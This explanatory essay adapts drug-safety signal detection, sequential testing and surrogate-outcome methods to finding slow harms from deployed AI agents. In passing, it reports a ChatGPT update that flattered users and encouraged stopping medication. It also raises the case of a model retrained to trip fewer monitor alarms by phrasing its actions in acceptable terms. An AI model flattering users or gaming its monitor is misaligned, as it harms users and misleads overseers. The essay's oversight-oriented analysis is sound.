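Large databases of these reports, such as the World Health Organization's VigiBase, cover thousands of drugs and reactions. Analysts remove duplicates and give each reaction a standard name before they count the reports. Reports about agents need the same treatment. If some customers write "lost records" and others write "missing rows", an analyst has to put both under one heading, or each count may be too small to notice.

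Software then compares the number of reports for each pair of a drug and a reaction with the number expected if the two were unrelated. A pair with far more reports than expected may be a signal, a pattern that suggests a new harm and justifies investigation but does not prove a cause. Specialists then read the individual reports for that pair.

Suppose an online marketplace for agents has received 200 incident reports about Agent A, 12 of which concern lost records. Of its 4,000 reports about all other agents, 40 concern lost records:

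| Reports about | Lost records | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $a = 12$ | $b = 188$ | 200 |
| All other agents | $c = 40$ | $d = 3{,}960$ | 4,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of lost-record reports in the two rows:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{12/200}{40/4{,}000} = \frac{6\%}{1\%} = 6.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 11.3. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses typical criteria for a signal: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, a confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. Agent A meets all of them, with a chi-squared value of about 39.

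The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses the same four numbers:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{12 \times 3{,}960}{188 \times 40} \approx 6.3.$$

The two ratios are close here because lost records are a small share of the reports in both rows. They differ more for common complaints. If 100 of Agent A's 200 reports and 1,000 of the other 4,000 were about slowness, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, used the ROR as its main measure partly because the ROR works well in models of how drugs interact. An analyst could use a similar model to check whether Agent A's lost records are mostly linked to one database tool.

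### Ratios based on a few reports

A ratio can easily be large by accident when the expected number of reports is tiny. Suppose a database covers 200 agents and 50 kinds of complaint, or 10,000 pairs, and chance alone would produce an average of 0.05 reports per pair. About 490 pairs will then have at least one report, which gives each of them a ratio of at least 20 (1 divided by 0.05). If an analyst sorted the pairs by ratio, Agent A's 12 reports would rank below hundreds of flukes.

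Bayesian methods reduce this problem by starting from an assumption about how large the ratios usually are and moving away from it as reports accumulate. In a simple version, the number of reports $N$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda E$, where $E$ is the expected number and $\lambda$ is the true ratio. If the starting assumption about $\lambda$ is a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the estimate is

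$$\hat\lambda = \frac{N + \alpha}{E + \beta}.$$

Setting both parameters to 2 has the same effect as adding two imaginary reports where two were expected:

| Reports | Expected | Raw ratio | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.48 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 120 | 24.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

The middle row is Agent A. Lost records make up 52 of all 4,200 reports, so 200 reports would contain 2.48 of them by chance. (The raw ratio is 4.8 instead of 6 because this baseline includes Agent A's own reports.)

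*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes more refined versions. The Gamma-Poisson Shrinker estimates its starting assumption from the whole database and combines two gamma distributions to allow for both ordinary pairs and real signals. Tan and colleagues also recommend reporting the uncertainty of each estimate. A ratio of 1.5 with an interval of 1.45 to 1.65 is much better established than the same ratio with an interval of 1.05 to 4.95.

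The drawback is that the first real case of a rare harm gets the same low estimate as a fluke. Someone should therefore read every report of a very severe harm, whatever the ratio.

### What the ratio can't show

A PRR of 6 doesn't mean that Agent A is six times as likely to lose records. The table omits runs in which nothing went wrong, so the 12 reports could come from 1,000 runs or from 10 million. The ratio also depends on unrelated complaints. If the developer had fixed a bug that caused 100 of the other 188 reports, lost records would make up 12 of the remaining 100 reports and the PRR would be 12, even though the agent lost no more records than before.

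The ratio doesn't show a cause either. Customers may choose Agent A for moving old databases, a job in which any agent would occasionally lose records. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that several published drug studies have used such ratios to infer causes or calculate how often a reaction occurs, which can lead to unjustified alarm.

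An agent operator with complete logs knows how many runs there were and can read the trajectories behind the 12 reports, whereas drug regulators have limited information about how many people took a drug. An outside organisation that collects reports about many companies' agents usually has neither the run count nor the trajectories.

### Under-reporting, publicity and masking

Many people who suffer a harm never report it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that even mandatory reporting systems can have low compliance, as with vaccine reactions. If people under-report every harm from every agent equally, the ratio stays about the same but rests on fewer reports. The ratio becomes misleading when reporting habits differ. For example, if Agent A shows a "report a problem" button after every database error and the other agents don't,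 its ratio will rise for that reason alone.

Publicity can have the same effect. Suppose a newspaper article about Agent A prompted 8 of the 12 customers to report losses that they would otherwise have ignored. Without the article, there would have been 4 such reports out of 192, and the PRR would have been 2.1 instead of 6. Analysts can check for this by recalculating the PRR from only the reports that arrived before the article.

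Masking is the opposite problem, in which a common event hides a rarer one. If an outage brings in another 1,000 complaints about Agent A, lost records fall to 12 of 1,200 reports and the PRR drops to 1. Another agent with a higher share of lost-record reports can also hide the signal. Suppose instead that the marketplace adds an agent with 200 reports, all about lost records. The comparison group then has 240 such reports out of 4,200, and Agent A's PRR falls to 1.05. The signal returns if an analyst leaves out the outage complaints or the other agent's reports, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation without the most common complaints and the largest sources.

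Comparing agents with each other doesn't help if they all have the same fault. Agents that run on the same underlying model may all lose records equally often, and each would then have a ratio of about 1. To find the harm, an operator would need the rate of loss per run and something to compare it with, such as the rate for an earlier model or human staff.

### Why people report late harms least

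In the Dutch database of suspected drug reactions, most reactions have a median delay of about one to two days after the patient starts the drug. Some of these short delays are real, because many reactions begin as soon as a drug takes effect. But Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2019), in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, also suspect selective reporting. People are less likely to connect a complaint with the drug after a longer delay, and they may blame the drug for a coincidental complaint that starts soon after they take it.

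Scholl and colleagues tested whether the ROR still works for slower reactions. They used 38,017 reports on pairs of drugs and reactions with a median delay of at least a week, and measured what share of the reactions listed in the official product information the ROR detected. It detected 60% of those with at least five reports, and 87% of those with at least 15 reports and a median delay of 60 days or more. A method based on unusual delays detected only 8–34% across the different settings.

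The ROR can therefore detect late harms once people report them. However, the test couldn't include reactions that nobody had reported, and it may favour the ROR somewhat, since some reactions may have been added to the product information because of an earlier high ratio.

Under-reporting of late harms is probably worse for agents than for drugs. Patients at least know that they took a pill. When a contractor overcharges a company four months after receiving its confidential budget, the finance department may not know that an agent sent the budget. Operators should look for the harms already on their list rather than wait for reports, for instance by checking the outcomes of a random sample of actions after six months. Spontaneous reports are more useful for harms that nobody thought of.

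### Testing again every week

If an operator runs an ordinary statistical test every week as outcomes arrive, and raises the alarm when the p-value first falls below 0.05, each extra test adds to the risk of a false alarm, as trying several risk windows does. The risk grows more slowly than it would with independent tests, because each test reuses the earlier data, but it keeps growing. An operator who tests a harmless agent indefinitely is practically certain to get a false alarm.

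The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US programme that analyses health records weekly, avoids this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain how it works. Let $c_t$ be the number of harms by time $t$ and $\mu_t$ the number expected if the product is harmless. The test compares how well the data fit the expected rate with how well they fit the higher rate that suits them best, which is $c_t/\mu_t$ times the expected one. When $c_t$ is greater than $\mu_t$, the logarithm of this comparison is

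$$\text{LLR}_t = (\mu_t - c_t) + c_t \ln\frac{c_t}{\mu_t}.$$

Otherwise $\text{LLR}_t$ is zero. The alarm goes off when $\text{LLR}_t$ reaches a critical value. Before surveillance starts, analysts decide how long to continue, measured by the number of expected harms, and calculate the critical value that keeps the risk of a false alarm over the whole period to at most 5%. If they plan to stop at 10 expected harms, the critical value is 3.47.

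Suppose an agent would normally have lost records three times by now but has done so eight times. Then

$$\text{LLR}_t = 3 - 8 + 8 \ln\frac{8}{3} \approx 2.85,$$

which isn't enough. A ninth loss would raise it to 3.89 and set off the alarm. An ordinary test would have raised the alarm at seven, because a harmless agent has only a 3.4% chance of seven or more. The operator thus needs two more cases in return for being able to check every week.

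A single incident can set off this alarm if it happens early enough, when only about 0.01 were expected. Kulldorff and Silva suggest requiring a minimum of three to six events before the alarm can go off. With a minimum of six, the critical value drops to 2.69, so eight losses would have been enough in the example.

Small increases take much longer to detect. With a limit of 10 expected harms and no minimum, the test detects a tripled rate 99% of the time and a doubled rate 69% of the time, but a 50% increase only 28% of the time. Extending the limit to 100 expected harms lets the test detect a 50% increase 98% of the time. The alarm then comes after an average of 30 expected harms, when about 45 have actually occurred.

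Weekly testing also doesn't make harms appear sooner. Kulldorff and Silva group harms by the date of exposure, so each week's count is final only when its risk window has closed. If a faulty contract clause from March leads to a wrong invoice five months later, the March figures won't be complete until August.

### When the expected number is wrong

MaxSPRT controls the risk of false alarms only if the expected number is right. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, tested this using 93 health problems that experts didn't believe the 2009 swine flu vaccine could cause, such as a bruised toe. They analysed US health records every month for nine months and calculated the expected numbers from the previous year's rates. Since the vaccine presumably caused none of these problems, every alarm was false:

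| Expected number | Ordinary tests | MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|
| Not corrected for bias | 28.0% | 18.3% |
| Corrected for bias | 10.8% | 5.4% |

After Schuemie and colleagues corrected the bias, repeated ordinary tests gave false alarms on 10 of the 93 problems and MaxSPRT on 5, so the twofold difference rests on few cases. Leaving the bias uncorrected had a larger effect, raising the false alarm rate even with MaxSPRT to 18.3%, more than three times the intended 5%.

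The correction uses the harmless pairs to measure the method's error. If the vaccine seems to cause bruised toes, the size of that apparent effect is the error, and analysts can allow for errors of that size when they test a harm that the vaccine might really cause. This makes some real harms harder to detect. A self-controlled case series, which compares each vaccinated person with themselves, had low false alarm rates, between 2.2% and 5.4%, with or without the corrections.

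An operator can run the same check. Suppose a company introduces an agent that handles only invoices, and the number of forgotten passwords seems to rise as well. The agent can't have caused that, so the expected numbers are probably too low, perhaps because the company has hired more people.

### When one group bears most of the harm

An average rate can hide severe harm to a small group of users. When COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, but at first treated it as a possible risk for everyone. Later analyses of the reports showed that the risk was mainly in younger men, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026).

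*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding groups that are overrepresented in reports of harm while those reports are still arriving. A sequential test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users, correcting for the number of groups tested. On real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method found groups that researchers already knew were at greater risk, using a fraction of the data from the original discoveries.

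Suppose small businesses are 10% of an agent's customers but send 30% of the incident reports. They may suffer more harm, or they may just complain more. If they send at most $b$ times as many reports per harm as the average customer, their risk relative to the average is at least

$$\frac{30\%/10\%}{b} = \frac{3}{b}.$$

If $b = 1.5$, their risk is at least twice the average, but if $b = 3$, the reports would be compatible with no extra risk. The operator can't estimate $b$ from the reports alone, so it would have to contact a sample of customers and find out how many harms they hadn't reported.

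### Incident reporting for AI

Public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, mostly contain news events involving many AI systems. They are useful for learning what can go wrong, but calculating a reporting ratio requires many individual reports about one identifiable system.

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting" to fill this gap. People affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain findings lead to action, such as returning to an earlier version of the system. As of June 2026, the researchers knew of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI.

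An April 2025 update to ChatGPT illustrates the need for a way to detect harm across many users. The update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. The complaints spread easily because the problem affected nearly everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots. Complaints about a fault that affects only a few users, in less striking ways, would not spread easily.

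Around the same time, people described on Reddit how relatives had developed severe delusions during long use of ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't fully explain them. They led to no comparably decisive response, perhaps mainly because there was no simple fix. But Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that the format of the reports also mattered, because likes and reposts gave a rough count of how many users had the same problem, whereas Reddit threads and magazine articles emphasised individual stories.

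Resolving each complaint separately isn't enough either. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the financial company concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the bureau's complaint database, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from them. Similarly, a company could repay every customer who complains about a wrongly refused refund and never discover that its AI agent refuses one valid claim in fifty.

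Who runs the scheme also matters. A developer can change the system but may ignore or hide the findings. Outside groups can put pressure on the developer, though they often lack usage data and stable funding. The organisation that deploys an agent is often well placed to run the scheme, because it knows how its staff use the agent and can change the rules for its use. In one hospital system, feedback from clinicians showed that an AI tool for writing medical notes tended to make mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule.

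Bommasani and colleagues recommend that California set up a government system that combines mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. They suggest starting with a narrow list of harms, so that reports are consistent and useful ones don't get lost among trivial ones, and revising the list as reports come in. This is sensible for harms that people can recognise, but the first list often misses slow harms, so the voluntary channel should accept any report from the start.

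They also suggest that developers who test enough before release and publish a summary could be exempt from some mandatory reporting. This would be a mistake for delayed harms, which short tests can't reveal.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues point to two articles on reports from individuals in the EU AI Act's chapter on monitoring systems after they reach the market. One way to report is to complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement of the Act. Such complaints will probably miss many slow harms, because an agent can harm people without breaking any rule, and someone who has noticed only one small mistake has little reason to suspect an infringement. The Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems also don't apply yet.

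### Monitoring across accounts

A provider can also look for patterns in its own traffic without waiting for reports. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor that combined evidence across user accounts caught 81–87% of simulated misuse campaigns. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75%, at a similar false positive rate. The cross-account monitor caught fewer campaigns as the amount of harmless traffic grew.

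The test covered deliberate misuse, in which the conversations belong to one campaign and so tend to resemble each other. Wrongly refused refunds have no common plan and look much like correct refusals, so a company still has to review a sample of claims to find them.

### Slow harm to users' well-being

Some harms develop over many conversations that would each pass a safety test. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list regret, hardened beliefs, loss of confidence in one's abilities and growing over-reliance among the harms that single-session tests tend to miss. For example, a model may comfort a user by agreeing with a complaint about their partner, but doing so every evening for three months may help end the relationship.

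Anderson and colleagues trace part of the problem to training. Developers often train models on people's immediate choices between two responses, which rewards agreement and reassurance because any regret comes too late to affect the choice. They therefore want providers to offer an optional mode optimised and evaluated for long-term well-being, using outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. They argue for this mode but don't test it. Some of their most serious examples are press reports, which show that such cases occur but not how often.

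Incident reports are a particularly poor way to detect slow harms. A user who has come to rely on a model may be very satisfied with it. Relatives may notice the change in the user first, so a reporting scheme should accept reports from them too. But neither users nor relatives are likely to notice a small average decline across many users.

A provider could measure a slow harm with a randomised study. Suppose it gives half of the participants a more agreeable version of a model and the other half a less agreeable one, then asks everyone about their well-being after six months. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the more agreeable version lowers the average by one point, the study needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a service with millions of users, and it would reveal an effect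 too small to recognise in any one person.

Without random assignment, heavy use could look harmful even if it had no effect, because people who are already lonely may talk to a model more. Leaving out people who stop early could also bias the result, as in the rofecoxib trial, so the provider has to survey them too.

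## Deciding what to do before a delayed harm is proven

A six-month study of users' well-being can't produce results for six months, and the number of users may have multiplied by then. Operators therefore often have to choose a response while the evidence is still weak. How long they can safely wait depends largely on how fast use of the agent is growing.

### What waiting costs when use is growing

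Suppose use of an agent doubles every two months and a harm takes six months to show. The harms that appear this week come from the agent's work six months ago, and use has doubled three times since then. With a latency $L$ and a doubling time $D$, the visible harm reflects only a share

$$2^{-L/D} = 2^{-6/2} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

of present use. An operator who divides this week's harms by this week's runs will underestimate the risk eightfold. If 10 harms appear in a week with 80,000 runs, the rate seems to be 1 in 8,000. But those harms came from a week with 10,000 runs, so the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

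If use has grown at this pace from the start, the total number of visible harms understates the total caused by the same factor. By the time 100 harms have appeared, the agent has caused about 800. The other 700 will appear even if the operator switches the agent off today, unless someone repairs what it left behind. Waiting two more months for better evidence would raise the number of visible cases to 200 and the number caused to 1,600.

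Growth in use also hides the slowest harms. Say an agent's use doubles every two months, and it causes two kinds of harm equally often, one that shows after two months and one that shows after ten. The visible cases of the fast kind come from when use was half of today's level, and those of the slow kind from when it was 1/32. The fast kind therefore makes up 16 of every 17 visible cases, and anyone estimating latency from them would wrongly conclude that nearly all harm shows within two months.

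A clean record is less reassuring too. If no harm has appeared from the $n$ runs that are at least six months old, the rule of three still allows a rate of about $3/n$. The agent has completed $7n$ runs since then, which could have caused about 21 harms that nobody can see yet. This number is the same whether $n$ is a thousand or a million, so a longer clean record doesn't reduce it while growth continues at the same pace. Slower growth does. To keep the possible number of unseen harms at or below $M$, the operator needs

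$$3\,(2^{L/D} - 1) \le M, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D \ge \frac{L}{\log_2(1 + M/3)}.$$

With a six-month latency, use may double no more than once every three months if the limit is 9 unseen harms, or once every six months if the limit is 3. An operator who finds that too slow has to shorten the latency $L$ by finding an earlier sign of the harm.

### Early signs that stand in for late outcomes

Medical researchers often use an early measurement, called a surrogate, in place of a late outcome. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink because waiting to compare survival would take years. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test of whether a surrogate is valid. As *Informed decision‐making* quotes his definition, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition is

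$$\Pr(Y \mid S, Z) = \Pr(Y \mid S),$$

where $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the late outcome. Once we know $S$, knowing which treatment a patient received must not help us predict $Y$. The surrogate also has to predict the outcome, and the treatment has to affect both.

For an agent, $S$ might be the number of unneeded permissions in an account after a month, and $Y$ a break-in within a year. The condition requires that two accounts with 20 such permissions each have the same risk of a break-in, whichever version of the agent manages them. It fails if the new version also writes passwords into a shared file.

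*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that a surrogate can be valid for one treatment but not another.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives. It randomised only patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by one of the drugs. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports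 that deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as likely on the drugs as on placebo.

Extra heartbeats predict death, and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs must also have affected the heart in a way that counting extra beats didn't detect. Fainting and other non-fatal complications were about equally common in both groups, so counting those wouldn't have given a warning either.

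A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor's alarms. Suppose runs with many alarms have led to more harm in the past, and the developer trains a new version of the AI until it sets off fewer. The new version may be safer, or it may have learned to describe its actions in terms the monitor accepts.

### Combining several early measures

One measure rarely captures everything that a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use an older dataset, which contains the early measures and the late outcome, to learn how well the early measures predict that outcome. They then apply this prediction to a new experiment in which the late outcome isn't known yet. In the simplest version, the estimated long-term effect is

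$$\hat\tau = \sum_j \gamma_j\, \tau_j,$$

where $\tau_j$ is the treatment's effect on early measure $j$ and $\gamma_j$ is the weight of that measure in the older data.

Suppose that in past data, each unneeded permission was associated with a 0.2-percentage-point higher chance of a serious incident within a year, and each unreviewed change with a 0.1-point higher chance. In a one-month test, a new version of the agent leaves 5 more unneeded permissions and 8 more unreviewed changes per account than the old one. The predicted increase in the chance of a serious incident within a year is $5 \times 0.2 + 8 \times 0.1 = 1.8$ percentage points.

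The method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** the accounts with the new version are comparable to the others, once known differences are taken into account. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the early measures together satisfy Prentice's condition.
- **Comparability:** the early measures predict the late outcome in the new experiment as they did in the older data. This is doubtful if the older data come from a very different agent.

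Hidden causes can make surrogacy fail even when the agent affects the harm only through the surrogate. An understaffed team may leave more changes unreviewed and also respond badly to incidents, so reviews would look more effective in the older data than they are. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method to such hidden causes.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of data on its participants. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learned the weights from 13,725 people at three others. The programme raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. Using only the first six quarters, the index estimated 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect faded. With only one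 quarter of data, the index estimated 1.1 points. The researchers knew six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results.

This problem is general. Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets can't be used to test whether the assumptions hold, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Testing them requires waiting for at least some late outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this for a company's revenue and found that, after the first month, the index gave practically the same effect as the real 18-month figures.

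Online platforms have the most experience with such predictions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts from 15 of them agreed that changes rarely help in the short run but hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) concludes from Netflix's experiments that faster testing is probably worth the loss of reliability. That argument is sound for a streaming service, which can easily withdraw a disappointing feature, but weaker for an agent whose mistakes remain after the operator withdraws it.

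Early indicators sometimes fail to predict later results. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. One workshop participant described how people can make an indicator useless by trying to raise it directly. For example, if activity after seven days has predicted activity after sixty, a team can raise the early number by sending everyone a notification on day seven, but that number then no longer predicts later activity.

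### Indicators for agents

Three indicators seem worth trying, though none has been validated against late harm:

| Indicator | Late harm it might predict | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that nobody has reviewed after two weeks | Faults that surface at the next restart or audit | Reviewers clear the backlog without reading it |
| Permissions the agent hasn't used for 30 days | Break-ins through the agent's account | The agent uses each one occasionally for no good reason |
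| A rising share of held actions that people approve | Harmful actions that reviewers let through | The agent has improved |

The approval rate is the hardest to interpret. Suppose a monitor holds 100 actions a week, 10 of which are harmful, and reviewers reject only those 10, so the approval rate is 90%. A year later, the rate is 98%. Perhaps only 2 of the 100 are now harmful and reviewers still reject both, or perhaps 10 are still harmful and tired reviewers reject 2 and approve 8. The operator can find out which by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions among the held ones and counting how many the reviewers reject, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

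Validating an indicator takes three kinds of evidence. First, the indicator should predict late harm in runs that the operator has followed for long enough. Second, changing the indicator should change the risk of harm. For example, an operator with 2,000 accounts could revoke unused permissions in a random half of them. If 2% of that half had a break-in over the next year, compared with 4% of the other half, that would be good evidence that unused permissions contribute to break-ins. Third, accounts with the same indicator value should have the same risk under different versions of the agent. If they don't, the indicator leaves out something that affects the risk, as the count of extra heartbeats did.

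Sigerson and colleagues describe two problems with using past experiments to check whether an early measure predicts a later one. First, chance can make the two measures move together. If one group happens to contain more careless teams, it will have both more unreviewed changes and more outages, even if the versions being tested are equally good. Splitting each experiment at random and taking the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other removes this false link. Second, companies stop obviously bad experiments early, so they have less long-term evidence on the harmful changes a safety indicator has to detect than on beneficial ones.

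Until operators have this evidence, they have good reason to look more closely when an indicator worsens, but little reason to relax a control when one improves.

### Judging whether the agent is the cause

When reports or repeated tests have produced a signal, someone has to judge whether the agent caused the harm. The usual starting point is a 1965 lecture by the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, lists nine considerations:

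- how strong the association is
- whether different people have found it in different places
- whether it is specific to one exposure and one kind of harm
- whether the exposure came first
- whether more exposure goes with more harm
- whether a plausible mechanism exists
- whether the explanation fits what else is known
- whether removing the exposure reduces the harm
- whether similar exposures cause similar harm.

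Hill didn't intend them as a checklist. They were meant to help answer whether any other explanation is as likely as cause and effect.

Hill gives the example of a delayed harm among nickel refiners in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of about 1,000 workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, when Hill would have expected about one. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when even one would have been surprising. The refinery had changed its process in 1923, long before anyone recognised the hazard, and no man who started work after that year developed nasal cancer. Hill regarded the evidence as proof, even though nobody had identified the substance responsible. Grouping an agent's harms by version allows the same before-and-after comparison.

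Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) reviewed the list using modern methods in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*. They give less weight to whether more exposure goes with more harm, because other causes can easily produce that pattern. For instance, large databases have more agent actions and more lost records, even if the agent loses none. They found little use for analogy or for a general fit with other knowledge. Instead of specificity, they recommend testing outcomes that the exposure couldn't have caused. For an invoice agent, forgotten passwords would be such an outcome.

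In drug safety, doctors can also stop a drug and see whether the reaction goes away. Restarting the drug gives stronger evidence, because a reaction that comes and goes by itself might have ended even if the patient had kept taking it. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* ranks a reaction that returns after a restart among the strongest evidence for a cause. *Correlation versus Causation* examined 226 reports of liver problems in people taking the painkiller flupirtine. The outcome of a restart was known in 14 cases, and the problem returned or worsened in 13 of them. Most of these patients had restarted the drug without medical supervision, since doctors would rarely take that risk deliberately. People may be more likely to report a restart that goes badly.

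Stopping and restarting an agent is a poor way to test whether it causes slow harms. In the growth example, 10 harms are appearing per week when the operator switches the agent off. Because use had been doubling every two months, the weekly number will keep rising for six months, to about 80. An operator who expected a quick improvement might wrongly conclude that the agent was not responsible. If the number fell within a week, the cause would probably be something else.

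A restart can also come too soon to show what caused a harm. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient who became depressed again after restarting a diabetes drug. About a quarter of the drug from the earlier treatment was still in the patient's body, so it's unclear how much the restart contributed. An agent's old permissions and settings can likewise make the result of a restart hard to interpret unless someone removes them first.

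Even experienced assessors find individual cases difficult. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) compares experts' ratings with ratings made with the help of AI agents. Both used the Naranjo scale, which turns ten questions about a case into a rating from "doubtful" to "definite". The ratings matched for 79% of 1,562 drug-reaction pairs. Answers about whether something else could have caused the reaction matched 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. A written report often doesn't contain enough information to rule out other causes.

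### Tests that a patient can't undergo

An agent's operator can often rule out other explanations for a suspicious action by experiment. If the operator recorded the state before the action and the model version is still available, the agent can repeat the task in a sandbox, a closed copy of its working environment. The operator can then change one thing at a time, such as a sentence in the instructions, and see whether the mistake disappears.

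Agents don't always act the same way, so one replay isn't enough. If an agent writes a faulty price clause in 10% of attempts, a single replay will usually look fine, but 30 replays have a 96% chance of producing the clause at least once ($1 - 0.9^{30}$). Replays show what the agent does, not what happens months later. That is enough for the price clause, because anyone can work out which invoices it will affect, but not for finding out whether customers will gradually lose trust in the company.

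To measure real consequences, an operator can run two versions side by side and assign work to them at random. When effects build up, it's better to assign whole customers or teams than single tasks. Otherwise both versions work in the same accounts, and a permission left behind by one can cause an incident during the other's task.

To detect a harm that both versions cause equally, the operator needs a randomly chosen group without the agent. Suppose 2% of a company's 20,000 customers would have a serious billing problem in a year anyway, and the agent raises this to 3%. The size of the group matters a great deal:

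| Customers without the agent | Expected problems among them | 95% interval for the agent's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (1%) | 4 | −1.0 to +3.0 points |
| 1,000 (5%) | 20 | +0.1 to +1.9 points |

With the smaller group, the operator would probably miss a harm that affects almost 200 customers a year. The operator also has to choose the group before release, because customers who lose the agent later may still suffer from what it did earlier.

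Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms usually reserve such groups for their most important changes, because they have to maintain two systems and withhold improvements from some users. If the company keeps updating the agent, the comparison measures the combined effect of several versions rather than the effect of any one. But when a late harm appears, the operator won't need to spend another six months finding out whether the agent caused it.

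### From closer review to withdrawal

Operators can do several things short of switching an agent off. The mildest is to review its actions more closely, for example by checking one in ten of its database changes instead of one in a hundred. This produces better evidence without blocking anything, but it won't help if reviewers don't know what the early stage of the harm looks like.

Narrowing permissions removes the suspected route to harm while letting the agent continue the rest of its work. For example, an agent suspected of losing records could still read a database and draft changes for a person to run.

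Permissions that expire limit how much exposure can accumulate. With a 30-day expiry and no automatic renewal, the cloud agent that takes an unneeded permission every day would never hold more than 30 of them. Expiry removes the permission itself, whereas a risk score can fade with time while the agent still holds the permission.

A staged release limits how many people are exposed while harms are still hidden. Suppose an agent causes one harm per 1,000 runs, each harm takes six months to become visible, and full use would mean 100,000 runs a month. If the operator starts with 1% of that, or 1,000 runs a month, then after nine months 3,000 runs will be at least six months old. There is a 95% chance that at least one of those runs will have caused a visible harm. By then the agent will have caused about 9 harms in total, compared with 900 under an immediate full release.

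The operator could do better by completing the 3,000 runs in the first month and then pausing for six months. This would give the same chance of seeing a harm, but two months sooner, and would cause only about 3 harms. But one month's tasks may not be typical, since they might not include the annual accounts, for instance.

Anyone who withdraws an agent needs a plan to find and repair what it left behind, and people who can still do its work.

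### How much evidence is enough

The best argument for acting on weak evidence is that waiting is also a decision, and sometimes does more harm than acting. In *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, Phillips and Goodman draw attention to the neglected end of Hill's lecture, where he calls for "differential standards before we convict". Hill would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or a fuel they liked for heating their homes.

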